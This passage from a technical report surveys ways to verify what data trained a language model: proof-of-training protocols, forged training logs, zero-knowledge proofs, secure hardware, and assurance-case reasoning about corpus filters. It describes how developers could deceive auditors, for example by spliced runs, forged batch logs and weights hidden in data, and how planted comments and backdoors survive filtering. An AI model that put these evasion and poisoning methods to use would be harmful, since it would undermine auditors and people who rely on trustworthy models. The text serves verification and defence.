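*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol in which a developer tries to convince an auditor that a stated dataset produced a stated set of weights. The auditor should nearly always accept true claims and reject false ones. An auditor could repeat the whole training run, but this would take as much computation as the original, and the weights would not match exactly because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers add up over a long run.

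Proof of learning, an earlier idea from 2021, was meant mainly for disputes over who owns a model. The owner logs the training run, and an auditor repeats parts of the run. The method only had to stop people from faking a log with less computation than training takes, but other researchers soon showed how to spoof early versions.

### The 2023 protocol

Choi and colleagues' protocol starts before training. The developer hashes every document, adds a random number of its choice, and hashes everything together into a seed:

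seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), random number)

Here H is a hash function and d₁ to dₐ are the documents. Public programs turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Any change to the documents therefore changes both.

During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as most developers do anyway. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights match the seed and that the last checkpoint is the released model.

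The auditor then tests whether each segment used the stated documents. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to documents it has just been trained on, predicting them slightly better than comparable unused ones. The auditor therefore takes 1% of a segment's documents and measures how much the model's predictions of each one improved between the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the stated order is false, each document has a 50% chance of improving more than the median document from the whole run. If 65 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.002.

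A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much of the stated data the developer skipped. The auditor finds the level of improvement that 10% of unused documents fall below. If only 2% of the segment's documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment (2% divided by 10%).

The auditor also looks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates. Finally, the auditor retrains every suspicious segment and a few random ones, starting from the saved checkpoint, and computes

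error = distance between the retrained and reported weights / average distance the weights moved during the segment

Repeating an honest segment several times shows how much error to expect from hardware alone.

### What the protocol caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also ran the overfitting test on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in larger models.

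In one simulated attack, the developer joined the start of one training run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorized the documents used before it. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump did not help, because they had not overfitted to any training data. The test for skipped data could also tell an accurately reported segment from one with 5% of its documents missing.

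Undisclosed additions are harder to detect, because an auditor without the added text can't test whether the model overfitted to it. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more in the form of web text or 5% more in the form of computer code. Both additions left a visible jump in the weights, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. The 5% addition is about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run, and they tested nothing smaller. The same share of the running corpus would be 28 billion tokens, enough for about 200,000 novels. They acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected, so the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

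The tests take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training run. The auditor computes the model's loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text (4 × 1% × 1/3). If a run has 1,000 segments, retraining 10 random ones takes another 1%. This would have a 65% chance of catching a developer who added data to 100 segments, but only a 1% chance of catching one who added data to a single segment.

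The auditor also needs access to the data and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. More importantly, the protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to text that the model writes during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a developer could also cheat by writing "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Retraining would produce the same weights, so the auditor has to read the code as well.

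### Different data, nearly the same weights

More than one dataset can account for the same weights, so an auditor who has only a finished model and a training log may be unable to tell which one was used. At each step, training changes the weights according to an average over a small batch of examples. The numbers 2, 4 and 9 have the same average as 3, 5 and 7, so the average alone doesn't show which three numbers produced it. In real training the average is a list of millions of numbers or more, so exact matches are unlikely. But the auditor has to tolerate small errors caused by the hardware, so a different batch only has to match closely.

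Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used this to forge training logs. They started with the log of a model that had trained on a particular example. For each batch in the log, they drew many substitute batches without that example and swapped in the one that would change the weights most similarly. An auditor who repeats any step of the forged log gets almost the reported weights. The forgery worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

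A developer accused on the basis of a membership score could present such a log in its defence, even if the accusation was true. The novelist might be better protected if her prose is very unusual, since Kong and colleagues could not forge logs for examples unlike the rest of the data. But they tested small image classifiers, and the percentages may be quite different for language models.

A forger has to know how a batch changed the weights before choosing a substitute for it, so it matters when the developer commits to the dataset. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, a hash of the whole dataset determines the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the reading order. This happens before training, when the developer does not yet know how any batch will change the weights. Removing a novel from the dataset later would change the seed, and neither the starting weights nor the order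 would match the saved checkpoints. The developer would have to train again and would almost certainly end up with different weights. Choi and colleagues argue for this informally but do not prove it.

If the developer publishes an ordinary dataset hash only after training, it can first forge the log and then hash a dataset that fits it. The hash would match that dataset but prove nothing about which data the model had used. A developer that receives its data in stages can commit to each stage before training on it, but a commitment made halfway through the run covers only the steps that follow.

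*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records the whole training run as it happens. After every update, the program condenses the weights into a much smaller summary and hashes it. It adds this hash and a hash of the batch to a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check them. Tampering with the weights without changing the summary requires altering many weights at once, which makes the tampering easier to detect in a replay. Auditors can then check whether the record contains a particular text.

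This made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. The fast version relies on disguised software that runs alongside the training program and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate this software, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the training code, memory and storage.

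### Zero-knowledge proofs

The 2023 protocol requires a developer to show its data to the auditor. The developer can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it carried out a computation correctly but doesn't reveal the numbers in it. The developer publishes commitments that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. Software then turns each training step into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the auditor only has to check an equation at one random point. With about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false equation will almost never pass.

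*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the training settings before training begins. The final proof shows that the released model was trained from that starting model with those settings, and that every batch came from that dataset. Each document's entry also records its source and licence. The developer can therefore prove, without revealing any of the training examples, that at most 5% of them were medical texts, for instance.

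Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proof system works with rounded numbers, which raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not name the base model or give its size. It also reports 10,000 steps for one pass through the data, although its largest dataset would need only about 3,100 at the stated batch size.

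*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the models it tested, which have 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a single LoRA update on a single text took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to produce the commitments. The slowest model took more than 13 minutes in total, so 10,000 such updates would take about three months on one GPU.

Pretraining changes all the weights and is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for language models. It cites Kaizen, a 2024 system that took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months, and GPT-2 has 12 times as many parameters as the classifier.

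Liang and colleagues therefore leave out the training process. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The novelist could get a trustworthy loss for her chapter this way from a model whose weights are secret, but that loss is still only a membership score. *ZKPROV* (2025) also has a narrower aim, to link a model's answer to a dataset that an authority such as a hospital has approved.

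A proof of the whole training run would make other checks possible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data. In principle, the novelist could ask the developer to search the corpus for her sentences and prove the result without showing her anything else. The costs reported for ZkAudit so far are for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters.

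### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the computer's operator cannot read or change through software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation, in which the hardware uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a measurement of the software loaded at the start. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can check which program ran. On Nvidia's newer systems, the protection also covers the connections between GPUs.

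Attesting to the program is not enough, because a training corpus is too large for protected memory and has to stay on ordinary disks, where the developer could swap files. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record as the program reads it. It combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on order, since training programs usually shuffle the data. The hardware then signs the combined hash together with measurements of the program and its output. On a machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, this added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

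Older machines protect only the main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the weights and the checking program on that processor, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and repeats a random selection of them to catch errors.

The auditor still has to read the training program, because the hardware would also sign a measurement of a program that loads a second, unmeasured dataset. Physical access is a bigger problem, because a developer that owns its data centre has unlimited access to machines it must not be able to tamper with. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not consider physical attacks on the hardware, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such checks could soon build on existing commercial hardware, but making them strong enough for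 regulators or treaties still needs research.

### How far the tests have gone

The largest published tests are a long way from the running corpus and its 10 trillion tokens.

| Method | Largest model tested | What the test covered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' protocol | 124 million parameters | A run of 8.8 billion tokens with simulated attacks | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining |
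| Liu and Sharma's signed record | 2.02 billion parameters | A training run | Up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof, all weights (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters | Training steps of an image classifier | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof, LoRA only (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | One update on one text | Up to 13 minutes |

It is unclear how large a training run anyone has attested with secure hardware. Secure hardware adds little overhead, so it could plausibly be used to attest the training of leading models if auditors trust the manufacturer and find a way to guard the machines.

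### What a complete proof would settle

If the developer of the corpus in our running example could provide a complete proof, it would establish the last claim in the opening section's table, that this corpus made this model. The proof would fail if the developer had also trained the model on a secret collection of pirated novels, which no manifest can rule out. If the proof succeeded, whatever auditors had learned by sampling and searching the committed files would apply to the data the model trained on.

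The proof would cover only the training from the starting weights onward. Akgül and colleagues start from an existing base model, so their proof covers the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. If the dataset includes synthetic text, a proof would also not cover the data used to train the model that generated it.

A proof would be equally valid if the corpus were bad. A recipe with the wrong quantities, a novel uploaded under a false licence and 250 documents planted by an attacker would all pass verification, as long as the developer had committed to them. Even Akgül and colleagues' limits on sensitive subjects depend on the labels in the developer's records, so a medical text labelled as general would count as general.

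## Can checking the process replace checking the content?

Claims about ten billion documents would be much easier to check if auditors could rely on good records instead of reading the documents. They would confirm that the developer had collected, filtered and stored the text properly, and infer that the text is as claimed. Safety engineers have argued for decades about a similar inference in software, which nobody can test exhaustively either.

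### The dispute in safety engineering

If a software failure could bring down an airliner, the target is less than one such failure in a billion flying hours. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, explain why testing cannot demonstrate this. Tests before release can generally demonstrate a rate of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in 1991 that demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours by testing would take 114,155 years.

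Many standards therefore prescribe a process. Under IEC 61508, a general safety standard, engineers give each safety function one of four levels, depending on how much risk it has to remove, and develop the software more rigorously at the higher levels. Redmill objected in 2000 that engineers could follow the prescribed steps carefully and still miss the target. In 2001, McDermid found that the evidence, though not conclusive, did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), McDermid adds that showing a correlation between standards and accidents is infeasible, and proposes judging a standard by how much uncertainty it removes.

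Other engineers want certifiers to examine the product. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue that certifiers should test software as they test a baby walker, using precisely defined tests with measurable results.

Habli and colleagues take a middle position. They see a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate, so they would base the argument on evidence about the product, such as test results, and use evidence about the process to show why those results deserve trust. A test result counts for more if the testers were independent of the designers and chose their cases systematically. For a corpus, the result might be that two readers found no private records in 4,000 documents. Process evidence would show how the auditor sampled the documents, who the readers were, and whether the files they read were the ones used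 in training.

### What AMLAS asks of data

Engineers set out such reasoning in an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the claim is about safety. They split the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK now need one before approval. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision. They recommend building the case from the start of development, so that it can influence the design.

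AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this approach to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask developers to write requirements for four properties of the data. Relevance means that the data matches the setting in which the system will work, and completeness that it covers the range of conditions there. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement and labelling, and balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a road-sign detector for a self-driving car:

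| Property | Requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the developers have to remove some signs |
| Completeness | The images cover every workable combination of rain, fog, glare and other conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so the developers added synthetic images |
| Accuracy | The box that marks a stop sign contains the whole sign | Trained staff drew the boxes, and reviewers checked a random sample |
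| Balance | Each sign appears equally often | The developers merged the rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped some speed-limit signs |

The developer also has to justify the requirements, log the decisions made while producing the data, and record the results of the checks. AMLAS uses both process-based and content-based evidence. To support a claim of accuracy, for example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest analysing how people assigned the labels, having experts review a random sample, and using several sources so that one faulty source cannot distort all the data. They add that good data makes it possible to train a safe model but does not guarantee one.

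### Which demands survive at web scale

The requirements for the road-sign detector all follow from a written description of where the car will drive. A general-purpose language model has no such description, because its users can ask about anything. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning and not for large language models. Even for traditional systems, they list as an open question how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

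Without a description of the model's use, a developer can show that part of a web corpus suits a specific purpose, such as answering questions in Portuguese, but not that the corpus is relevant in general. Completeness is also hard to show without such a description. For a detector that recognises 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations to check for gaps. Nobody could write such a list for everything people ask a chatbot, but a developer could still use a shorter one, for example by confirming that the corpus has usable text in each of 50 languages.

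It is hard to justify a corpus's balance of topics, even though it is easy to measure. For example, a classifier can estimate how much of the corpus is about medicine, but no specification gives the right amount. Developers usually choose the mix that gives small models the best test scores. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't provide a safety argument for the mix.

Accuracy means something different in pretraining than in labeled data. A person can mislabel an image of a road sign, but in pretraining the correct answer is the next token on the page, even if the page is false. The developer can check that the extraction program copied the page faithfully and that the record of its source is right, but checking whether the page is true still takes a knowledgeable reader.

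The demand for logs remains the most workable, because a program can record where each document came from and what happened to it even if no one has specified the ideal corpus. But the logging program can have bugs, and Ashmore and colleagues, whose earlier survey introduced the four properties, ask developers to test it like other software.

### The case for checking the process

Processing records can cover every document. Suppose the running corpus is stored in 10,000 files of a million documents each, and the privacy filter skipped one file. An auditor who reads 4,000 random documents has a two-in-three chance of drawing none from that file, and any they did draw would probably look harmless. A program that compares the filter's log with the list of files would find the skipped file immediately.

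Records also contain facts that the text doesn't show. Two websites may publish the same rye bread recipe, one with an open licence and one without. A list of numbers written by a biased model can pass the bias on to a model trained on it. Because the list looks like any other, a record of which model wrote it may be the only warning. Similarly, because detecting hidden backdoors is an unsolved problem, Ashmore and colleagues advise developers to get data from trustworthy sources and protect it from tampering in transit.

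Checking the process need not take more work as the corpus grows. The auditor reads the filter's code once, whether it ran on a million documents or ten billion, and can check that it ran as recorded by rerunning it on 3,000 random documents. If every result matches the record, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the recorded results are wrong, whatever the size of the corpus. Reading a sample of documents also need not take more work for a larger corpus, but a computer can compare three million filter results when the auditor needs a tighter limit.

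China's GB/T 45654 standard already combines the two approaches, with checks of collection records as well as samples of the content.

### Did the filter work?

A log can show that a filter ran without showing that it worked. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports how many documents remained after each filter. The address filter left 258.4 million (7.17% of the original total), and the language filter then left 144.3 million (4.00%). The language filter therefore removed about 114 million documents, but these totals do not show how many of those removed were in the right language.

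The developer can answer this objection by measuring the filter's errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing the precision and recall of several rules for removing benchmark questions before choosing one. The chosen rule removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the different 13-token runs in any test item. If each word counts as one token, this rule would correctly keep the recipe in the earlier rye dough example, which shares only four of the question's 16 runs, or 25%. It would miss the forum post that gives the answer, because the post shares none. The precision and recall of such a rule are therefore much better evidence than a statement that the developer applied it.

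An auditor can also test the whole pipeline by adding marked documents to a copy of the raw data, running the pipeline on it, and counting how many marked documents remain after each step. Using a copy keeps the test documents out of the training data. Software engineers did something similar in the 1970s, when they planted bugs in a program and used the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained.

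*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes a test of this kind called HalfLife. The researchers replaced real comments on archived web pages with their own and processed the pages with public tools. The extraction program preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the later filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. About 4% of the planted comments therefore remained after extraction and filtering.

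Most of the other 96% of planted comments disappeared because the pipeline discards most pages of that kind. Pages with ordinary comments passed the same filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the losses don't show that the pipeline detected the planted comments. An auditor who wants to know whether a hazard filter works should count only the documents that this filter removed, not those lost in extraction or deduplication.

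The test documents also have to resemble the real ones. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a small change in punctuation raised the share of crawler-trap text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. A test using only the unchanged text would have made the filters look far better than they are. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect a model's final test data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to hide that data from the developers. The same rule makes sense for testing filters, because developers who know the test documents can tune the filter to catch them.

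### Unforeseen faults and false records

Developers build filters and tests for faults they have thought of. To find other faults, people have to read randomly chosen documents without a checklist and report anything strange. Readers in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found whole language collections with no usable text, which a log of successful downloads would not have revealed. Once readers discover a fault, the developer can write a filter for it and add examples to the pipeline test.

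Open-ended reading is a good way to find common faults, but the objection still holds for faults that are rare or that a reader cannot see.

Records can also be false, through error or dishonesty. Habli and colleagues note that a process can produce bad evidence because of unreliable tools, flawed methods or incompetent staff. An independent auditor can compare some records with outside evidence, such as archived pages and suppliers' contracts. If 1% of the records are false in ways that such checks would reveal, checking 300 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

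As with sampled documents, the developer should publish a hash of the records before the auditor chooses which ones to check. Neither safeguard reveals a dataset that the developer left out of the records. Detecting that omission would require a proof of training.

### A claim about dates

Suppose the developer of the running corpus claims that *it fetched no page in the corpus after 30 June*. An assurance argument for this claim has four parts:

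1. Every web page in the manifest has a fetch date of 30 June or earlier. A program can check all the entries.
2. The dates are right. On 30 June, the developer published one hash covering every raw page it had collected so far. Any page covered by that hash was in its files by then, whatever its clock showed.
3. Later processing added no newer pages. The records link each finished document to a raw page, and the auditor reruns some of the steps to check the links.
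4. The model trained on nothing outside the manifest. Without a proof of training, the auditor has to rely on the developer's logs for this.

The argument does not require anyone to read the pages. Searching them for events from July onwards could disprove the claim, since a page fetched in June could not contain the result of an August election. But finding no mention of later events would add little to the argument.

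When text has been republished, the developer's claim can be true even though the corpus contains an earlier copy. Suppose the novelist posts a story on her website in August that a magazine put online in May. The corpus may contain the magazine's copy, and if it does, anyone who inferred from the claim that the model was not trained on the story would be wrong. Ruling out such copies would require searching the corpus for the text itself.

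### A claim about hazardous text

Suppose the developer also claims that *under 0.1% of the documents are hazardous*, as judged by two trained readers with a written guide. According to the records, a classifier checked 10.2 billion documents and removed 200 million. The auditor can't tell from these figures alone, even roughly, how many of the remaining ten billion documents are hazardous, and so needs two measurements.

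The readers first judge 10,000 random documents from before the filter and find 80 hazardous ones, or 0.8%. A separate team then inserts 2,000 known hazardous documents, and the filter misses 60, or 3%. The estimated share after filtering is

0.8% × 3% = 0.024%

or about 2.4 million documents. Using the 95% upper limit for each measurement, 0.96% and 3.7%, raises this to 0.036%, still well below 0.1%.

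The estimate assumes that the filter catches real hazardous documents as easily as the inserted ones. If it misses 15% of the real ones, the share is 0.12% and the claim is false. The readers should therefore also check 10,000 random documents from the finished corpus, which would take each of them about three months. If they find no more than four hazardous documents, the 95% upper limit on the share is below 0.1%.

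At this threshold, most of the evidence comes from the final sample. The records mainly show that the readers sampled the right files and that the filter ran on all of them. The records matter more for a stricter claim, such as fewer than one hazardous document in a million. To support that claim by reading alone, each reader would have to check three million documents without finding a hazardous one, which would take nearly 80 years. Since 0.8% of the unfiltered documents are hazardous, the filter could miss at most one in 8,000 hazardous documents. The auditor could support that figure by inserting 24,000 hazardous documents before filtering and finding that none remained afterward. A program can count any that remain, but the strength of this evidence depends on how closely the inserted documents resemble the real hazardous ones.

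AMLAS would also require the developer to justify the 0.1% limit. That limit allows up to ten million hazardous documents, which may be acceptable for some harms but is far too many for planted backdoors.

### Which evidence can support which claim?

The table below assumes that the auditor has the files used in training, except in the last row, which is about whether the auditor has them. "Alone" means that this kind of evidence can be enough by itself, and "jointly" means that it is enough only when combined with another kind marked "jointly".

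| Claim | Process-based | Content-based | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page was fetched after the cutoff | Alone, if outsiders can confirm the dates | Can only disprove it | Can only disprove it |
| A named model wrote all the synthetic text | Alone, if an auditor can rerun the prompts | Can only disprove it | Little use |
| At least 5% of the text is Spanish | Little use without language labels | Alone, with a sample | Rough estimate from the tokenizer |
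| Most pages have no serious errors | Little use | Alone, with expert readers | Little use |
| An exact passage is absent | Little use | Alone, with a full search | Can only disprove it |
| A particular text was used | Alone, with reliable training records | Alone | Alone, if the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage |
| Under 0.1% of documents are hazardous | Not without content-based evidence | Alone, with a large enough sample | Little use |
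| Under one in a million documents are hazardous | Jointly | Jointly | Little use |
| No test question is present in any wording | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| No backdoor with an unknown trigger is present | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Everyone who granted a licence had the right to | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| This corpus, and nothing else, produced the model | Jointly | Not enough | Jointly |

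When no evidence can support a claim, a developer can sometimes make a narrower one instead. For test questions, it could use an exam written after the last fetch date and kept private. Its records could then show that the exam itself was not in the corpus, though similar older questions might be. For licences, it could claim only that it has a contract for every purchased text. The last row requires both the developer's commitments and the weights saved during training, and even with both, the published methods can miss small additions.

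### Testing the model instead

A corpus causes harm only through the behaviour of models trained on it, so one could test that behaviour instead of examining the data. This is often the better approach when the question is about behaviour, and tests can also reveal problems that come from other parts of training. Even for the experiments that filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the best evidence came from questioning the models.

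Behavioural tests have the same difficulty with rare failures as tests of aircraft software. If a model answers a million random prompts without a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is three in a million. A service that answers a billion such prompts a day could still produce 3,000 harmful replies daily. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model with a backdoor could pass every test if no tester typed the trigger.

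A model's good behaviour is also weak evidence about its training data. In the planted-opinion experiments described earlier, fine-tuning hid most of the effect in the larger models, so a tester might have noticed little even though the planted text was in the training data. Behavioural tests also cannot show whether the developer had permission to use a novel or kept someone's medical record.

Feakins and colleagues argue that testing a finished AI system is not enough to show that it is safe. They write that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The comparison supports checking how a developer chose and filtered its data. It is imperfect, though, because aircraft engineers know a great deal about which design decisions prevent crashes, while AI developers know much less about how a particular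 choice of data affects a model's behaviour.

Engineers can use both kinds of evidence. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) proposes controls on both the product and the process, based on a model of the whole development cycle. For a language model, data records can help testers decide what to try. For example, if a pipeline test shows that the hazard filter misses most documents in Turkish, testers can write more of their prompts in Turkish.
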